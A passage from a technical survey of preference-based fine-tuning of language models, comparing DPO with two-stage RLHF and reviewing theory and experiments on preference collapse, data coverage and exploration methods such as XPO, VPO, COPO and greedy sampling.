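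In the extreme form of this mismatch, a minority preference virtually disappears from the model's answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They show that replacing the KL divergence with another member of a broad class of divergences does not remove the bias.

Their remedy is to reward entropy instead of penalising divergence from the reference policy, which makes each response's probability proportional to $e^{r}$. As an earlier section showed, an entropy bonus without a reference model tends to produce gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues tried it on OPT-1.3B, an older Meta model, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) rose to 2,344, compared with 7 under the KL penalty. They therefore applied the entropy bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference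 policy and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

The measure of success was the KL divergence between the model's relative probabilities for two responses and those implied by the reward model. The modified method lowered this from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. But this measure compares the probabilities of exact strings. Longer strings have much lower probabilities, and one opinion can have thousands of wordings, so a large difference between the probabilities of two responses need not mean that the model strongly favours one opinion. A 60–40 split in preferences can also come from careless labelling rather than different tastes, in which case there is no reason for the model to reproduce it.

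Preference collapse is a property of the optimum that DPO and PPO share. It can explain why a trained model's answers differ from people's preferences, but not why DPO and PPO produce different models.

### Weak rewards and weak policies

Early comparisons of DPO with PPO gave conflicting results. The original DPO paper reported that DPO did better. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024) reported that PPO with a perfect reward signal beat DPO on safety and programming tasks with Llama models. In the same year, Ivison and co-workers found that PPO could also beat DPO on Tülu 2 models if the reward model was good.

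*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* attributes the pattern to the quality of the reward model. In the original DPO paper, the reward model started from GPT-2 Large and was relatively weak. The theory in *Understanding the Performance Gap* assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and covers the case where a network cannot represent its target.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
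|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | The methods tie | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can win |

If only the reward model is too weak, two-stage training optimises the wrong reward. DPO avoids this because it has no separate reward model. If only the policy is too weak, two-stage training still finds the available policy with the highest true score, whereas DPO finds the one whose implied rewards best predict the preferences, which may be a different policy.

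Two-stage training and DPO give different models in the two-token example if the policy network is too limited to make its second token depend on the first. The rewards for *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* are 2, 0, 1 and 1, with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy. Two-stage training with the true reward produces a model that writes *a* as the first token 64% of the time and as the second token 78% of the time, and scores 1.152. DPO with unlimited comparisons of responses from the reference policy produces a model that writes *a* as the first token 50% of the time and as the second token 71% of the time, and scores 1.119. The optimum for an unrestricted policy is 1.240.

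DPO does not favour a as the first token, because both first tokens are equally good on average when the second token is random. Reinforcement learning takes into account that the policy can usually follow a with another a. This advantage depends on the better reward model. If the reward model also had to score each token separately, two-stage training would produce exactly DPO's policy.

The researchers tested these cases with the same GPT-2 model on a safety dataset, using another model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Two-stage training did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. The experiment confirms that the mechanism can matter, but the researchers chose the restrictions to match the theory, so we can't infer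 from it how often either weakness occurs in large models.

### When data are limited

The same paper finds a second disadvantage for DPO, which applies even if both networks can represent their targets. A reward model only has to learn the reward, but DPO's policy has to match the soft Q-function. The Q-function of an early token depends on both the reward and what the reference model might write next, so it can be complicated even if the reward is simple.

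To make this precise, the paper considers responses of two tokens, described by $d$ numerical features, of which only $k$ affect the reward for the first token. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error in predicted reward differences is of order

$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\;\text{ for the reward model},\qquad \frac{d}{n}\;\text{ for DPO}$$

Ignoring constants, with $d=1{,}000$ and $k=50$ the reward model needs about a third as many comparisons for the same error.

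The proof assumes linear models and treats the parameters for the second token as known. The reward model must also search for the best set of $k$ features, which is impractical if $d$ is large. For a practical estimator, the paper proves only an error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound for DPO needs roughly $n\ge d^2$, and with that many comparisons $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ is larger than $d/n$. The theory therefore shows no advantage for the practical estimator where that lower bound applies. Experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs give more direct support, since the ordinary reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's log-ratios as the data became scarcer.

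### Are rewards simpler than policies?

Swamy and colleagues reached a similar explanation through experiments. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same starting model and preference data for every method. They used the DPO loss for both online and offline training, which removed the usual algorithmic difference between DPO and PPO. For online training, the current model wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair.

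Online DPO won more comparisons judged by GPT-4o. A round of online training also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human judgements. The researchers then tested several possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training takes more steps | Gave both methods the same number of steps | Online DPO still won |
| Online training has a better KL penalty | Used the same penalty in both | Online DPO still won |
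| Additional samples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripled the number of prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Used only responses from the starting model | An online round still improved the DPO model |

In the last test, however, when all the stored responses came from the starting model, online DPO that began from that model only matched offline DPO. Part of online DPO's advantage in the main experiment may therefore come from the fact that various other models had written the stored summaries.

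One explanation is that good summaries are easier to recognise than to write. A reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is optimal for that rule. Offline DPO searches among all policies, including those optimal only for complicated rewards. In principle, one could restrict DPO to policies that are optimal for simple rewards, but the explanation's proponents know of no convenient way to do so other than two-stage training.

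This is consistent with the theorem that rewards and policies determine each other, because computing the optimal policy from a reward is much harder than the reverse. Computing a reward from a policy takes only a sum of log-ratios, while computing the optimal policy from a reward requires solving the whole reinforcement-learning problem.

Several results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. Ordinary reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than models whose reward had to be a sum of token log-probabilities. Adding DPO's reference policy lowered accuracy further.

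Swamy and colleagues also predicted two cases in which the advantage should disappear. The first was two-word summaries, which are hardly more difficult to write than to judge. The online round added at most about 1 percentage point here. In the second, the reward counted how many words of a human-written summary appeared in the model's summary in the same order. A judge would have to know the human summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The online round brought no improvement in this case.

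These tests support the prediction but do not rule out other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so stored data cover them better. For the word-matching reward, a reward model that was not given the human summary cannot score new answers accurately, so online training gets little useful feedback.

Razin and colleagues instead argue that the gap between the two kinds of reward model arises because log-ratio rewards rely on superficial token-level cues, and they present evidence against alternative explanations. On this view, much of the difficulty comes from how the network computes the reward rather than from the task's complexity.

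Varying the amount of data could help separate the explanations. The gap should eventually close if DPO falls behind because policies take more data to learn, but some of it should remain if DPO's network cannot represent the optimum. Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO was 10–12 percentage points ahead at every dataset size they tried. They suggest that even their full dataset was far too small to close the gap, but a permanent limit on what the policy network can represent would produce the same result.

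### Responses missing from the data

Offline training has a further problem with responses that the data do not include. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with a reference probability of one third, and the data compare only $y_1$ with $y_2$. Labellers prefer $y_1$ 73% of the time, and $\beta=1$. DPO then requires the policy to make $y_1$ about 2.7 times as likely as $y_2$, but places no restriction on $y_3$. Both of these policies fit perfectly:

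| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Reckless policy | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The DPO loss does not distinguish between them. Online training measures the penalty on the policy's own responses, so it penalises the reckless policy. It can still produce that policy if the reward model wrongly gives $y_3$ a high score.

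Swamy and colleagues credit Song and co-workers with a 2024 proof that offline methods need better coverage than online methods for this reason. But Swamy and colleagues argue that poor coverage cannot fully explain the gap between offline and online methods, because adding an explicit KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO narrows the gap without closing it.

Yunhao Tang and co-workers concluded in a 2024 industry study that responses from the current model are valuable in themselves. Whether these responses add information depends on who or what labels them. If a reward model trained on the stored data labels them, they can help training but contain nothing new about human preferences, which is consistent with the point that sampling adds no information. If people or a program judge them, they provide new information about exactly the responses that the model now gives.

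Nishikawa and Suzuki (2026) analyse the second case in *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards*. They model a task like a mathematical proof, in which each step becomes visible only after the previous one is solved. If a random attempt gets past each step one time in ten, only one attempt in a million gets past six steps. But a model that has learned the first five steps gets past the sixth in about one attempt in ten.

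Under a weak penalty, sampling only from the reference policy can provably limit improvement to a logarithmic rate. If the shortfall from the best achievable score shrinks like $1/\log n$, for instance, halving it requires squaring the number of observations $n$. Sampling from the current policy gives a shortfall of roughly $n^{-1/5}$ in one setting, so halving it takes 32 times as many observations. The result assumes a uniform reference policy and noisy numerical scores, including scores for partial responses, so it does not apply directly to human comparisons of complete answers.

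### Deliberate exploration

Even online training can miss good responses if it only samples from the current policy. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this for online DPO with only two possible responses. If the reference policy rarely gives the better one, then with substantial probability online DPO stays well below the optimum for at least

$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

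rounds, each with one new comparison. With $\beta=0.05$ this is only 6 rounds, but with $\beta=0.01$ it is about 134,000.

Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here each $\tilde y_i$ is a response from the reference policy, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of exploration. Because training minimises the loss, this term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy already gives. Each new comparison pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy.

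This encourages useful exploration because of the link between policies and values. By path consistency, $V^*(x)$ equals the reward of any complete response minus $\beta$ times its log-ratio under the optimal policy. For a given reward, a lower log-ratio on familiar responses implies a higher value for the prompt, which means that better responses must exist elsewhere. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore favours one with an optimistic estimate of the value.

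In the three-response example, XPO favours the reckless policy. That policy soon samples $y_3$ and gets a label for it. The label shows whether the optimism was justified, and if $y_3$ is bad, the next update can correct the mistake. The same behaviour is dangerous offline because no new label arrives.

After $T$ rounds, Xie and colleagues prove that the best policy found by XPO falls short of the optimum by at most about

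$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C\log|\Pi|}{T}}$$

ignoring some logarithmic factors. $R_{\max}$ is the range of rewards, $V_{\max}$ limits the size of $\beta$ times the log-ratio, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $C$ measures how well a single distribution could cover the responses of all of them. In the two-response problem, $C$ is at most 2, however unlikely the better response is under the reference policy. The bound requires Bradley–Terry preferences, deterministic transitions and a candidate set that contains the optimum. XPO must also minimise its loss exactly, which is hard because the extra term makes the loss non-convex. In a small first experiment, XPO matched other versions of online DPO with much less preference data.

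### Optimism online and caution offline

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) introduces a closely related method, VPO, that also works offline. VPO adjusts the fit of the reward according to $J^*(r)$, the best score achievable under reward $r$. It favours rewards with a high $J^*$ online and rewards with a low $J^*$ offline, where the aim is to keep the policy from relying on untested responses.

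Preferences alone cannot determine $J^*$, because they leave the absolute level of reward open. VPO removes this freedom by requiring the average reward to be zero under a fixed calibration policy, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. Averaging the equation for $V^*$ over this policy then gives

$$J^*(r)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy for $r$. VPO can therefore add its adjustment to the DPO loss without training a reward model. Online, the adjustment pushes the policy away from the calibration policy, much as in XPO. Offline, it pulls the policy towards it. With the reference policy as the calibration policy, the offline version selects the cautious policy in the three-response example.

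If the calibration policy instead consists of the chosen responses in the data, offline VPO becomes DPO with a bonus for making those responses more likely. Developers had already added similar terms to keep chosen responses from becoming less likely, and VPO gives a theoretical reason for them.

Cen, Mei and colleagues tested the offline version of VPO on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions where the correct answer is always preferred to the incorrect ones, the kind of certain preference that causes problems for DPO. VPO performed consistently well with three language models and avoided the over-optimisation seen in the baselines, DPO and IPO. In simulated online bandits, optimism did slightly worse during the first 100 rounds but better later.

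Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* that such methods measure novelty by the language model's own probabilities, which need not reflect how uncertain the reward is. Their method, COPO, trains a small additional network to estimate how often similar responses have appeared in the data, and adds a bonus of roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a response with estimated count $N$. COPO outperformed other online methods on instruction-following tests with Zephyr and Llama 3 models. The theory behind the bonus assumes that rewards are linear in known features, and the bonus matches the count-based form exactly only for a finite table of prompts and responses.

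### When the KL penalty explores by itself

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that no exploration bonus is needed in some cases. The algorithm fits a preference model to all the comparisons so far, computes the optimal policy for that model, and samples one response in each new comparison from that policy. The other response comes from the reference policy, as in XPO.

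In ordinary bandit problems, such a greedy method can abandon a good option after a few unlucky results. The KL penalty prevents this. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every possible optimal policy satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta}\le\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le e^{1/\beta}$$

The policy therefore keeps trying every response the reference policy can give, and new comparisons eventually correct its mistakes. The total regret, meaning the shortfall summed over all $T$ rounds, grows only logarithmically with $T$. Wu and colleagues prove this for Bradley–Terry preferences and for general preferences, which need not follow from any single reward.

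| Method | Growth of total regret | Main assumptions | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | About $\sqrt T$ | Candidate set contains the optimum; bounded log-ratios; Bradley–Terry preferences | $e^{2R_{\max}}$ |
| VPO, online | About $\sqrt T$ | Linear rewards with parameters of size at most $B$; Bradley–Terry preferences | $e^{2B+B/\beta}$ |
| COPO | About $\sqrt T$ | Linear rewards with parameters of size at most $B$; Bradley–Terry preferences | About $e^{B}$ |
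| Greedy sampling | $\log T$ | Finite candidate set contains the true preference model; rewards from 0 to 1; whole responses as single actions | $e^{1/\beta}$ |

The results for greedy sampling and XPO are compatible because the bound for greedy sampling contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=1$, about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and nearly 500 million at $\beta=0.05$. When $\beta$ is large, the penalty keeps the optimal policy close enough to the reference policy that ordinary sampling explores sufficiently. When $\beta$ is small, the greedy policy may still try every response in principle, but so rarely that the guarantee has no practical value. Xie and colleagues designed XPO for this situation.

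XPO's bound avoids the explicit factor $e^{1/\beta}$ but has another exponential factor, which comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When one response is far better than another, labellers almost always choose it, so each comparison reveals little about the size of the difference. If rewards range over 5 units, the best response beats the worst 99.3% of the time, and XPO's factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Greedy sampling has the same factor when $\beta=0.1$ and rewards range between 0 and 1.
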